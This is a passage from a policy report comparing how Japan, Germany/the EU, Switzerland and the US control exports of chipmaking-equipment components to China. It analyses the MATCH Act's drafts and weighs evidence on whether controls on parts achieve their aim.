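The Japanese list describes machines rather than subsystems, but it also appears to cover parts and accessories of listed chipmaking equipment. A chuck that a Japanese company makes only for a listed etcher may therefore need a licence. A Daihen generator or Fujikin valve used in many kinds of machine normally would not need one. Horiba's pressure gauges are a different case, because Japan, like the United States, controls accurate corrosion-resistant gauges under its nuclear list.

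Japan also has catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted goods when the exporter knows of a dangerous use or the ministry tells it to apply for a licence. These controls originally covered uses related to weapons of mass destruction, and the ministry publishes a list of foreign end users of concern. In October 2025 Japan tightened the controls related to conventional weapons, including those on selected goods going to countries such as China. None of these controls is equivalent to the American control on toolmaking, so a Japanese supplier can generally sell an unlisted generator to a Chinese company that makes etchers for commercial chip plants and has no known link to weapons.

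Japanese law has no general ban on servicing chipmaking equipment. An engineer can fly to Shanghai to repair an etcher, but the company needs a licence for any listed part or listed technology the engineer supplies.

#### Germany and the European Union

Germany applies the EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, and some national controls. In July 2024 it added several chip and quantum items to its national Export List, including electron microscopes for imaging chips and technology for making the newest kind of transistor. The European Commission then updated the EU-wide list, effective 15 November 2025. The update covers equipment for atomic layer deposition, epitaxy (the growth of crystal layers), lithography and etching. Exports of listed items to China need a licence.

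The EU's entry 3B001, like the American one, covers specially designed components and accessories as well as machines. But the EU regulation doesn't define "specially designed", so German suppliers have no list of grounds for releasing a part from control. A standard catalogue generator from Trumpf or from Comet's Aachen factory is hard to describe as specially designed for one listed machine. If a toolmaker commissioned its own version, the supplier has less certainty than an American competitor, because it can't cite a rule that releases the part once it is used in an unlisted machine. It may still be able to persuade BAFA, the German licensing office, that the part is a general one.

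Germany controls the pressure gauge under 2B230 too. A Pfeiffer turbomolecular pump of the size used on an etch chamber would normally need no licence, because the EU's vacuum pump entries come from the same nuclear and chemical-weapons lists as the American ones.

Article 4 of the regulation, the EU's main catch-all control, covers unlisted items intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo. Whether the military provision covers China is debatable, because the EU's embargo on China comes from a 1989 political declaration and the regulation defines an arms embargo more formally. Article 4 applies only if the exporter knows of such a use or has been told of it by the authorities, so an order from a commercial toolmaker doesn't trigger it by itself.

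The regulation treats repair and maintenance as technical assistance, which needs a licence if it concerns a listed item and one of the uses in Article 4. German law adds some national restrictions on assistance for weapons. A German technician can therefore usually service a generator in a commercial Chinese fab.

#### Switzerland

Switzerland's Goods Control Ordinance closely follows the lists of the international regimes and the EU. It covers specially designed components of listed chipmaking machines and includes the nuclear entry for pressure gauges. In 2025 the Swiss government added controls on advanced chip and quantum technology that a group of like-minded countries had already adopted. The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) issues the licences.

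INFICON needs a Swiss licence to export a typical gauge from Balzers, because Swiss controls also cover exports from Liechtenstein. VAT doesn't need a licence for a standard gate valve, but it does for a valve with wetted surfaces of nickel alloy or another listed material, because Switzerland also applies the nuclear and chemical-weapons control-list entries.

The Swiss catch-all control mainly concerns nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and their delivery systems. Switzerland has no Entity List for chip companies, no control on supplying toolmakers, and no general restriction on servicing commercial chipmaking equipment.

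### How far the laws differ

The countries' control lists are most similar on the gauge. All three countries, the United States and China belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which wrote the specification. Exporting the gauge requires a licence, but each government can approve one for a commercial chip plant if it is satisfied that the gauge won't go to a nuclear programme. The nuclear entry doesn't require the government to consider how advanced the plant's chips are.

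The laws differ most on the generator. The US requires a licence to send an American-made one to any toolmaker in China because of what the buyer makes, while Japanese, German and Swiss officials would have to find a connection with weapons before stopping an unlisted one. A German supplier could defend its government's approach on the grounds that it sells an ordinary industrial product and that a commercial etcher factory isn't a weapons plant. BIS starts from the premise that the ability to make advanced chips is itself a military concern. If so, a catch-all control that requires evidence of a weapons programme will apply too late to most chipmaking parts. Otherwise, the American control has little security benefit and mostly shifts the order to a supplier in Aachen.

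The table assumes a commercial Chinese toolmaker with no Footnote 5 entity, Huawei connection or known weapons use involved. It also assumes that foreign-made parts contain less than 25% controlled US-origin content.

| Law that applies | Stainless-steel gate valve | Generator that ordinary etchers also use | Typical capacitance pressure gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law, American-made part | No licence, unless the toolmaker is on the Entity List | Licence | Licence |
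| US law, part made in Japan, Germany or Switzerland | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |
| Japanese law, part exported from Japan | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| German and EU law, part exported from Germany | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Swiss law, part exported from Switzerland | No licence | No licence | Licence |

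## The MATCH Act and controls on components as such

Under present law, a Chinese toolmaker can usually buy a German generator without a US or German licence if ordinary etchers also use that generator. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would block most such sales. It would control a chipmaking component if China can't make an equally good one in quantity, and it would give allied governments a deadline to adopt the same controls. The bill is not yet law, but congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

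The name stands for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the House version on 2 April 2026, and Senator Pete Ricketts leads the effort in the Senate. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), contains no new control-list entries. It would order BIS and the State Department to write rules with two main controls:

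- Country-wide control: covered equipment and components would need a licence for almost any buyer in China.
- Facility control: nearly all goods, whether for chipmaking or not, would need a licence when they go to certain Chinese chipmakers or to any Chinese toolmaker.

Both controls come with a "policy of denial". This is stricter than the presumption of denial that BIS generally applies now.

### A test of what China can make

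The country-wide control covers chipmaking equipment "or a component therefor" if the item has one of several links to the United States and the agencies find that no "country of concern" makes it both:

- in high volume;
- with capabilities comparable to those of the product that the global market leader sells.

The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, but only China has a large chip equipment industry. A component would stay controlled if a Chinese laboratory built an excellent prototype but nobody made it in volume. Fast generators would also stay controlled if a Chinese factory made thousands of slower ones.

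The specially designed test releases a generator from control if even one ordinary etcher also uses it. Under the MATCH Act's capability test, control depends on whether a Chinese buyer could get an equivalent at home, regardless of how many machines share the generator. This better measures what a control would deny the buyer, but it is harder to apply. A supplier can check a parts list, but it can't easily find out how well a Chinese competitor's generator performs or how many the competitor ships.

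The agencies would have 60 days to make the first list. They would also have to decide how broadly to define each product. If "radio-frequency generators" is one category, the best model on the market could keep the simplest ones under control. The original bill also fixes the comparison at the date of enactment, so a component would apparently stay covered even if a Chinese company caught up two years later. (The whole act would expire after five years.)

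The MATCH Act covers some items from the start, including all deep-ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, all cobalt deposition equipment and all cryogenic etch equipment, which works at very low temperatures. It also covers anything in 3B001, 3B002 or 3B993 unless the agencies decide otherwise. The 12-element chuck made only for a 3B993 tool would therefore come under a country-wide control, which BIS chose not to impose in December 2024.

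Another clause adds all equipment that already needs a licence for "any destination in a country of concern". Read literally, the clause covers ordinary 3B991 etchers, because they need a licence for Iran and North Korea. The sponsors presumably meant licences for China.

### Almost any link to the United States

The bill applies to any item that "is or can be made subject to" the EAR. It gives these examples of foreign-made items that qualify:

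- an item that is the direct product of US software or technology, or that comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is such a product;
- an item with more than zero controlled US-origin content;
- an item containing a chip that someone presumably designed or made with US technology, software or equipment.

Zero thresholds and chip-based jurisdiction already exist, but only for certain equipment, buyers and destinations. The bill would extend them to goods of every kind. The $4,000,000 Japanese etch tool with 3% controlled US-origin content is outside the 25% rule, but under the bill either its American pressure gauges or the chips in its controller would be enough to bring it under US jurisdiction.

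It is less certain whether the bill would cover a plain Swiss gate valve. The valve has no chip and no controlled American parts, but the factory may machine or test it on American equipment, and the bill doesn't require that equipment to be on the control list. Even if the factory uses no American equipment, the bill might still cover the valve, because the phrase "can be made subject to" has no obvious limit. Almost none of the present rules apply to the valve, but its maker could not count on being exempt under the bill.

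### Every Chinese toolmaker

The facility control covers plants in China that make advanced-node chips. It also covers any facility that belongs to, or has ever belonged to, one of these companies:

- SMIC, CXMT or Yangtze Memory, which an earlier defence law already singles out;
- Huawei or Hua Hong;
- any maker or developer of chipmaking equipment with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a country of concern.

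The control would cover toolmakers whether or not BIS had put them on the Entity List. It would cover a newly founded subsidiary from its first day, so BIS would not have to name the subsidiary or revive the suspended 50% Affiliates Rule. Because the control applies to "all applicable items", it would cover a laboratory pump or an office computer as well as parts for an etcher.

The original text also includes facilities that manufacture "at the direction of" a Chinese toolmaker, which would settle the doubtful case of the Malaysian contractor that builds machines to a Chinese company's design. It includes companies that have a joint venture, joint research agreement or similar arrangement with a covered company as well. Read literally, a German subsystem supplier that agreed to develop a generator with a Chinese toolmaker could make its own factory in Germany a covered facility.

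The act exempts foreign-owned chip plants from the country-wide control and from the part of the facility control that concerns advanced plants, provided they already exist when the act becomes law and remain foreign-owned. A Korean company's existing memory plant in China would qualify, but a new one would not.

#### Servicing

The original bill would require a licence to service any applicable item in a covered facility. "Servicing" includes installation, calibration, repair, testing, diagnosis, software updates, training, process adjustments and passing on good maintenance practice, whether in person or remotely.

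The current limits in section 744.6 apply to US persons, and mainly to tools in advanced plants. Under the bill, a Japanese engineer in Osaka who helps a Chinese toolmaker calibrate a Japanese generator over a video call would also need permission. The bill covers training and process adjustments, which matters for parts suppliers because a generator often needs tuning before it works well in a new chamber.

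### The deadline for allies

Diplomacy comes before the new controls on foreign goods. In the original bill, the sequence runs as follows:

1. On enactment, the agencies start asking allied governments to adopt both controls.
2. By day 60, they send Congress a list of covered equipment and facilities.
3. By day 90, they brief Congress on the talks.
4. By day 150, they certify that every allied supplier country has adopted the controls, or they name the countries that haven't.
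5. They then extend US controls to covered goods from the countries they have named.

The agencies can postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking verifiable steps. If a country adopts the controls later, the agencies can lift the US controls for goods from that country.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it gives the Netherlands, Japan and other allied suppliers 150 days to match US restrictions. The bill defines an "allied supplier country" as any country outside the countries of concern that produces covered equipment. Covered equipment includes components, which widens the group considerably. Switzerland could qualify because of Comet's matching networks, and Malaysia because Comet makes them there too. Malaysia would then face the same deadline as the Netherlands, although it is not a US treaty ally and has little reason to ban sales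 to Chinese toolmakers.

The country-wide control would apply to US suppliers regardless of what the allies did. By day 150, the agencies would have to ensure the control covered all US-origin equipment and components that passed the capability test. A Colorado company can currently sell a 3B991 generator to a Chinese plant that it knows makes only older chips. Under the Act, it would lose that sale if China had no equivalent generator.

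### Putting conditions on American parts

If an ally doesn't adopt the controls, the agencies can claim jurisdiction over its tools directly. They can also restrict what foreign companies do with "essential components" that are already under US jurisdiction. The second method would let BIS influence the sale of a Japanese tool without claiming that the tool itself is subject to the EAR.

Suppose a Japanese toolmaker buys generators from Colorado. At present, using them usually doesn't restrict where it can sell the finished tool. Under the fallback, BIS could require a licence before anyone builds the generator into a covered tool for China. The toolmaker could still use Colorado generators in tools for Korea or Texas. If it put one in a covered tool for China without a licence, BIS could penalise it for misusing an American part or cut off its supply.

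The toolmaking control already sets conditions of this kind on listed American parts for Chinese companies' machines. The fallback would do the same for machines that allied companies make and sell to China.

Controlling components as such has a legal advantage, because US authority over a generator made in Colorado is much harder to dispute than authority over a Japanese machine containing a Taiwanese chip. But its effectiveness depends on whether the toolmaker can do without the part. A Japanese toolmaker might switch to generators from Comet, Trumpf or Daihen for its Chinese orders, and then for all its orders, because a single parts list is cheaper to manage. American suppliers would lose business, and the tool would still reach China unless the agencies also claimed jurisdiction over it directly.

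The threat is stronger for a lithography machine's light source, because ASML's subsidiary Cymer has its main operations in California. ASML could buy lasers from Cymer's competitor Gigaphoton, but it would have to redesign part of the machine around them and depend on the Japanese government not to restrict the supply.

### The committee's version

The bill has 19 Republican and 9 Democratic cosponsors, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April 2026, according to AIP's legislative tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. Two days earlier, Baumgartner's office had finished a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The replacement gives allies 240 days and softens the policy of denial to a presumption of denial. It also drops the words that fix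 the capability test at the date of enactment, so a component could come off the list once a Chinese company caught up.

For parts suppliers, the main addition is a review that names particular subsystems. Within 90 days, and then every year for five years, the agencies would have to assess which equipment and components are "key chokepoint" items. The text gives these examples:

- electrostatic chucks;
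- deep-ultraviolet light sources;
- certain radio-frequency power generators;
- impedance matching networks;
- optics and lasers.

The agencies could still leave an example off the final list. They would then have to explain their method to Congress and certify that the government has no information indicating that the item qualifies. An official who has even one contrary report on file would find that hard to sign, so the named subsystems start at a disadvantage. Valves, pumps and pressure gauges are not among the examples, although the agencies could add them. (Another bill, the STRIDE Act, also calls for allied governments to align their controls on subcomponents.)

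One very broad clause in the committee text automatically includes subsystems, parts and components that "are incorporated into" equipment that already needs a licence with a presumption of denial. The licence requirement most naturally describes the equipment, not the part. If so, a standard gate valve would be a chokepoint item because 3B001 etchers contain it, and none of the release grounds in the specially designed test would exempt it. BIS has avoided this result since 2013.

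Baumgartner removed that clause from the version he proposed in June as an addition to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The June text keeps the 240 days and the named subsystems. It also requires the agencies to consult allies when identifying chokepoint items.

| | Original bill, April 2026 | Committee text, April 2026 | Proposed defence amendment, June 2026 |
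|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Standard for Chinese products | The global market leader's product, at enactment | The global market leader's product | Products that the United States and allied suppliers sell |
| Automatic coverage of components | Those in 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993, unless the agencies remove them | Those in 3B001 and 3B002, and apparently every part inside certain licensed equipment | Those in 3B001 and 3B002 |
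| Subsystems named for review | None | Chucks, generators, matching networks and others | The same |
| Chinese toolmakers' facilities | All, along with many of their partners | All | All |
| Licence review for goods | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The two later texts also widen the fallback. They suggest removing the EAR exemptions that allied countries now have, which would include the exempt-country list. They also mention General Prohibition 10, an existing rule that bars people from dealing in or servicing an item if they know someone has violated the EAR in connection with it. If an American generator reached SMIC unlawfully, a Japanese engineer who knew this and repaired it could already be breaking US law. The agencies could restrict servicing by issuing guidance on that rule, without writing a new one.

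BIS would also have to send "is informed" letters to the heads of companies that make chokepoint equipment or components in allied countries and in countries of concern. For example, the chief executive of a German generator company could receive a letter setting out the company's obligations and the penalties for ignoring them.

### One generator under the bill

The German generator from the earlier example is a catalogue product that fits 3B991 and contains ordinary chips but no controlled American parts. Suppose Germany has not adopted the controls by the deadline.

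The generator is an applicable item because of its chips. The agencies then have to decide whether Chinese companies make comparable generators in high volume. They might well reach different answers for a simple model that delivers steady power and one that switches rapidly between several power levels. The next table applies the original bill to both possible answers and ignores the literal reading that would cover all 3B991 equipment. None of the buyers is Huawei or a Footnote 5 entity, and the two chip plants make only older chips and have no link to the companies the bill covers.

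| Buyer in China | Present US law | If China makes no equal in volume | If China does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese toolmaker | Outside the EAR | Policy of denial | Policy of denial |
| Chinese-owned chip plant | Outside the EAR | Policy of denial | No new control |
| Chinese solar-cell factory | Outside the EAR | Policy of denial | No new control |
| Existing Korean-owned chip plant | Outside the EAR | No new control | No new control |

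The toolmaker would lose access to the generator whatever the result of the capability test, because the facility control has no such test. The result matters only for other buyers, such as the solar-cell factory. If no Chinese generator matches it, the factory would need a licence even though it will never use the part to make chips, because the country-wide control applies regardless of the buyer's purpose.

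The committee text would produce a similar pattern with a presumption of denial, but it would require the agencies to consider generators by name. A sensible review would probably set a performance threshold and leave simple generators to the facility control, which would spare most solar-cell factories while still keeping the generator from Chinese toolmakers.

### The defence bill

The MATCH Act's best chance of becoming law is the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a 15 July news item from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's version would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. In August, American Compass and two other conservative groups urged House leaders to keep all three in the final law. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) noted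 that the White House and the tech industry opposed the bills.

Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had not publicly backed the bills before 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last the leaders needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported a day later that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and expected to release the defence package within days. Congress is aiming for a final vote before its year-end break.

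The reported compromise gives allies 150 days. Negotiators probably took this from the Senate side, since the House texts of April and June had moved to 240 days. Negotiators also softened the rules on servicing, so ASML and other companies would need US permission to service restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban. Faisal's account doesn't mention components. Until the leaders publish the text, a generator company can't tell whether the named subsystems, the capability test or the control on every Chinese toolmaker is still in the bill.

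### The dispute with allies

The sponsors argue that China is exploiting gaps between American and allied controls. The original bill's opening findings call Chinese toolmakers critical to China's efforts to make advanced chips, and conclude that the toolmakers should not benefit from American or allied components. Ricketts makes the same argument about China's domestic chip industry. The sponsors also want "a level global playing field", which would address American toolmakers' complaint about their foreign rivals.

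The bill also reflects some frustration with the executive branch. ChinaTalk contrasts the yearly updates to the controls under President Biden with the Trump administration's reluctance to tighten them, and presents the bill as Congress's own attempt to do so. A statute with deadlines would limit how long BIS could wait to act.

European governments object mainly to the bill's method. The Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) quotes the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that allies should settle export controls through consultation rather than have them imposed unilaterally. The Dutch government called the bill an unacceptable extension of US jurisdiction. Supporters can reply that the bill puts diplomacy first and lifts the US controls on any country that adopts its own. However, the allies would be negotiating over terms that Congress had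 already fixed, and they could choose their own legal method only if it had "the same practical effect".

Five months is also a short time for what the bill requires. An ally could add machines and generators to its control list fairly quickly, as Japan did with machines in 2023. The facility control is much harder, because Japanese, German and Swiss catch-all rules depend largely on a link to weapons or military use. Those governments would probably need new legal powers, and EU law might complicate the work for Germany. The 240 days in the committee text would be more realistic, though still tight.

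China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimated that the proposed controls could cut the company's expected 2028 revenue by 10%. Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon could also lose revenue. A Japanese official could object that Japan already has its own licensing system, and that the United States would be replacing Japan's judgment with its own. The sponsors respond, correctly, that national judgments have left gaps, but those gaps don't entitle the United States to decide every case.

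China has objected to this kind of control for years. When BIS announced the December 2024 rules, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in China's trade with third countries. The next day it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a ban it later suspended. Allied governments that adopt the MATCH Act's controls would have to expect similar retaliation, and their manufacturers also need Chinese minerals. Supporters can argue that giving in to such threats would let China veto any control that mattered. That is a fair argument for controlling lithography machines, but a weaker one for controlling a generator bound for a solar-cell factory.

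American component makers also have reason to worry. The committee text tries to protect US companies by barring any extension of the deadline that would harm their technology leadership relative to allied rivals. It also provides that the act does not direct agencies to impose unilateral controls where allied controls lack the same practical effect. That provision is hard to reconcile with the order to cover all US-origin chokepoint items by the deadline. A Colorado company would cite the provision on unilateral controls if its German competitor was still shipping, but an official under pressure from Congress would cite the order to cover all items.

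The administration's position may matter as much as the bill's wording. A senior European official said that when the EU complained, the White House answered only that Congress was acting on its own initiative. The administration would decide which components China can't match, whether an ally's controls are good enough, and how hard to press a German or Malaysian supplier that ignored the letter from BIS.

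## Whether controls on parts achieve their aim

The case for controlling parts has four premises, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. Dependence: Chinese toolmakers rely on foreign subsystems.
2. Slow replacement: Chinese suppliers can't match those subsystems soon.
3. Effective denial: a US ban, with or without allied bans, would cut the supply.
4. Worthwhile delay: the setback to China's chipmaking outweighs the lost sales, the retaliation and any faster Chinese substitution.

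Most of the public evidence concerns whole tools, which bears on these premises only indirectly.

### The Select Committee's study

The most complete figures come from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, which the House Select Committee on the CCP published in October 2025 after an 11-month investigation. The committee obtained data for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025 from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron, which together hold 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment. Staff also used Chinese corporate records, open sources and data on US licence applications. They assumed the companies' figures were accurate, gave each company a summary of the relevant findings to comment on, and did not look for violations of the law.

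Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five toolmakers' products and services in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. That was 39% of the toolmakers' combined revenue, up from about 25%. State-owned enterprises accounted for 69% of the 2024 spending. Five chipmakers on at least one of three US government lists, including SMIC and Yangtze Memory, were among each toolmaker's top 30 Chinese customers. Of the three lists, only the Entity List controls exports. The totals are approximate because the toolmakers' fiscal years don't line up, but that can't explain the 66% increase.

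One of the House Select Committee on the CCP's nine recommendations is that BIS propose a rule restricting exports to China of components important for making chip equipment. BIS would ask the industry which components those are, accept confidential answers, and update the list every year. The committee argues that toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from outside vendors, so a ban would force Chinese toolmakers to develop more parts at home.

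The five companies' $38 billion in sales is good evidence that Chinese chip plants still want foreign machines, but much weaker evidence about parts. The total would not include a generator that a Chinese toolmaker bought from Comet or a pump it bought from Ebara, because neither supplier is one of the five. It does include the spares and servicing that the five sell to chip plants, but the committee doesn't separate these from new machines. The "half or more" figure also describes toolmakers in general, not Naura or AMEC.

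China's purchases of foreign tools can fall, making it look less dependent, even as its purchases of foreign parts rise. For example, if a fab in Wuhan replaces a Japanese etcher with a Chinese one that contains a German generator and a Japanese pump, foreign tool sales fall, but the Chinese toolmaker has bought two foreign subsystems.

### Dependence on foreign subsystems

The direct evidence that Chinese toolmakers depend on foreign parts is mostly testimony and examples. In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House hearing, McGuire (2025) said that China remains extremely reliant on American and allied components to build its chipmaking tools. McGuire, who helped develop the US controls as a White House and State Department official, named the United States and Japan as the two largest suppliers of subsystems. Alex Rubin, a former CIA analyst, made a similar point in Nikkei Asia's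 *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* (2026), comparing Chinese toolmakers to the maker of the C919 airliner, which assembles the aircraft in China from American and European parts.

Lithography is the clearest example. Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany is the only supplier of ASML's lenses and mirrors, and ASML has told investors that it would effectively cease business if Zeiss stopped supplying it. Chinese lithography companies have no comparable optics and have turned to less efficient designs, according to the Select Committee. This evidence is strong for lenses but doesn't apply to generators or valves, which several companies in different countries make.

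Trade statistics are a poor measure of China's dependence on imported parts. Pumps, valves and pressure gauges for chipmaking equipment normally share customs codes with those used in other industries. Parts of chipmaking machines do have a code, 848690, and TradeInt's *China Export Data for Semiconductor Equipment Parts Under HS Code 848690* puts China's exports under it at $3.2 billion in 2025. So China has a sizeable parts industry. But the total doesn't distinguish precision subsystems from machined brackets, and exports don't show what Chinese toolmakers still have to import.

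Customs data are also a poor guide to whose technology China is buying. Nikkei Asia found that China imported about $2 billion of chipmaking equipment directly from the United States in 2025, the least since 2017. Yet Applied Materials, Lam and KLA earned nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025. Servicing explains some of the gap, and much of the rest comes from their factories in Asia. Imports from Singapore reached $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. Customs data probably obscure the origin of parts in the same way, since VAT, Comet and INFICON all have factories in Malaysia.

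A rough test of how much Chinese toolmakers depend on American parts is how they fared after losing easy access to them. The toolmaking control has covered listed American parts since October 2022, and Naura has needed a licence for even EAR99 parts since December 2024. Its revenue was still about $4 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, more than four times the figure for all of 2020. Naura is unlikely to have grown this much if it needed a steady supply of new American parts, unless it had very large stockpiles or was getting the parts illegally. But it may depend heavily on Japanese and European parts, which it could still buy.

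Chinese toolmakers therefore probably depend on foreign parts in general, but much less on American ones. Their dependence is harder to judge for each subsystem, because reliable public figures for the Chinese-made share of generators, chucks or valves are hard to find. Anyone drawing up a list of components to control would need those figures.

### How soon Chinese suppliers could catch up

In 2017 Chinese toolmakers supplied 2% of the world's fab equipment, and I-Connect007's *Domestic Supply Chain Shuffle* put the share of Chinese subsystem and component makers even lower. The toolmakers have since grown quickly, though estimates of their growth differ.

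Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reported that the share rose about ten percentage points in one year to reach 35%. Van Gerven (2026), in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, traced the 35% figure to the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives a lower estimate. Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026), in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), measured Chinese companies' share of world sales instead.

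| Measure, 2025 | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All equipment at fabs in China | About 35%, up from about 25% in 2024 | Wang; van Gerven |
| Etching and thin-film deposition equipment in China | Above 40% | van Gerven |
| All equipment in China | 23.2%, up from 8% in 2021 | Yole Group |
| World sales of etch and clean tools | 10.2% | Dohmen and Feldgoise |
| World sales of deposition tools | 9.8% | Dohmen and Feldgoise |
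| World sales of lithography tools | 0.2% | Dohmen and Feldgoise |

A simple calculation supports the lower estimate. SEMI, the equipment industry's trade association, put equipment spending in China at $49.3 billion in 2025, about 37% of the world total of $135 billion. If Chinese toolmakers sold all their etch and clean tools at home, and China bought the same share of the world's etch and clean tools as of equipment overall, then 10.2% of the world market would be about 28% of the Chinese one, well below 40%. The estimates may differ because one is based on the number of machines, which gives a cheap cleaning tool the same weight as an expensive one, and the other on money spent.

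On either estimate, Chinese etching and deposition tools are gaining fast, but lithography tools are barely gaining. Li (2026), in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*, reported in November that Yangtze Memory's most advanced flash memory still depended on foreign equipment. According to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026), AMEC's chairman, Yin Zhiyao, wants the company to cover more than 60% of high-end equipment categories within five years.

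The best evidence on parts comes from people in the industry. An executive at a Taiwanese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that Chinese versions exist of every foreign tool, material and component, though they may not be as durable or reliable or perform as well. Durability and reliability matter a great deal in parts because a valve that sheds particles or sticks after a few months can ruin wafers worth far more than the valve, so a fab has good reason to pay extra for one with a long record. Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Chipmaking Equipment Quality Standard to Boost Industry Competitiveness* (2026) reported that China published its first quality standard for chipmaking equipment and components in November 2026. The industry had previously relied on general manufacturing standards. Its leading company, Naura, led the work on the new standard, which suggests that Naura sees inconsistent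 quality as a problem and wants to fix it.

China's effort to build an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine shows how hard some parts are to replace. The prototype contains components from older ASML machines, according to a Reuters report that TrendForce, a market research firm, summarised. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, although people close to the project think 2030 more realistic. So even one of the country's highest technical priorities has had to salvage foreign parts. (It also shows a limit of export controls, which can stop a new lens from leaving Germany but can't do much about one that is already in China.)

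The premise that controlled parts are slow to replace is well supported for lithography optics but weak for ordinary valves and simple generators. Public evidence is too limited to be confident either way about the subsystems in between, such as fast-pulsing generators and chucks with many heating zones.

### Whether denial would cut the supply

#### Parts for new machines

A toolmaker designing a new etcher can choose its suppliers. McGuire, who favours much stricter controls, told the hearing that tools can often use competing subsystems from several vendors, and called the lack of limits on Japanese and other allied vendors "a significant loophole". He said that allies restrict only components specially designed for controlled tools. That is true of generators and standard valves, but Japan, Germany and Switzerland also require licences for many pressure gauges.

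Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, gave Nikkei Asia the critics' argument that controls without allies hurt American companies while listed Chinese toolmakers keep operating, because Europe and Japan can supply many of the same parts. Dean Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, reached a similar conclusion about tools in *Export Control Loopholes* (2025), calling the present arrangement "the worst of both worlds". Neither opposes controlling parts as such. Ball told Congress that uncontrolled components let Chinese companies rebuild advanced equipment, and wanted the United States to use the foreign direct product rule if diplomacy failed.

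There is some evidence of this kind of substitution for whole tools. The Select Committee compared sales to Chinese companies that were already restricted at the time of sale:

- Applied Materials, Lam and KLA: down 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million
- Tokyo Electron and ASML: more than tripled, to $1.23 billion and $2.98 billion respectively

The contrast overstates how much business foreign companies took from American ones. ASML accounts for most of the foreign total, and no American company makes competing lithography machines. The share of the two companies' Chinese revenue that came from restricted companies grew by only about half, so their total Chinese revenue must have at least doubled, and much of the increase came from China buying more overall. Measured sales to restricted companies also rise whenever the United States adds an existing customer to the list. Tokyo Electron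 is the better comparison because it competes directly with Applied and Lam, and its sales fit Kurland's account.

Parts are probably easier to substitute than tools, because a toolmaker that changes its pump has to requalify one subsystem, while a fab that changes its etcher has to redevelop a manufacturing process. Some American parts are exceptions. McGuire said that advanced ASML and Tokyo Electron tools contain highly sophisticated subcomponents that only American companies make, and a US ban on those could work without allied controls. In February 2026, the leaders of two House committees asked the administration to seek allied controls on all equipment and subcomponents that China "cannot produce indigenously", India Weekly reported. If that failed, they wanted the United States to consider barring American components from the most important tools bound for China.

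If the United States, Japan, Germany and Switzerland imposed a joint ban, a Chinese toolmaker would have to rely on Chinese parts, stockpiles, suppliers in other countries and smuggling. Smuggling is a bigger worry for parts than for machines, because a pressure gauge fits in a suitcase and a lithography machine needs several aircraft. Witnesses at the 2025 hearing complained of staff shortages at BIS, which enforces the controls, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025). A joint ban would also require negotiators to agree a common list with the Japanese and German governments. Benson and Linafelter (2026) write in *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that BIS has lost experienced negotiators and cut back its contact with foreign governments.

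#### Spares for installed machines

A chip plant has less choice of replacement parts than a toolmaker because each part has to fit an existing machine and a working process. Losing one supplier can therefore stop production within weeks or months, while a ban on parts for new machines mainly affects later capacity.

American parts appear to matter even for foreign machines. In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied several times for US licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers that the Select Committee links to Huawei. None of the applications that the committee reviewed had been approved. The committee didn't identify the items or show that any machine stopped for lack of them, and ASML could still ship most things from the Netherlands. But ASML presumably wouldn't have applied if it could easily have done without the items.

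Chinese plants have several ways of coping:

- **Salvage.** An industry executive told Nikkei Asia that plants take consumable parts from one machine to repair others.
- Copies: unauthorised vendors make parts from leaked designs, a practice that ChinaTalk describes as rampant.
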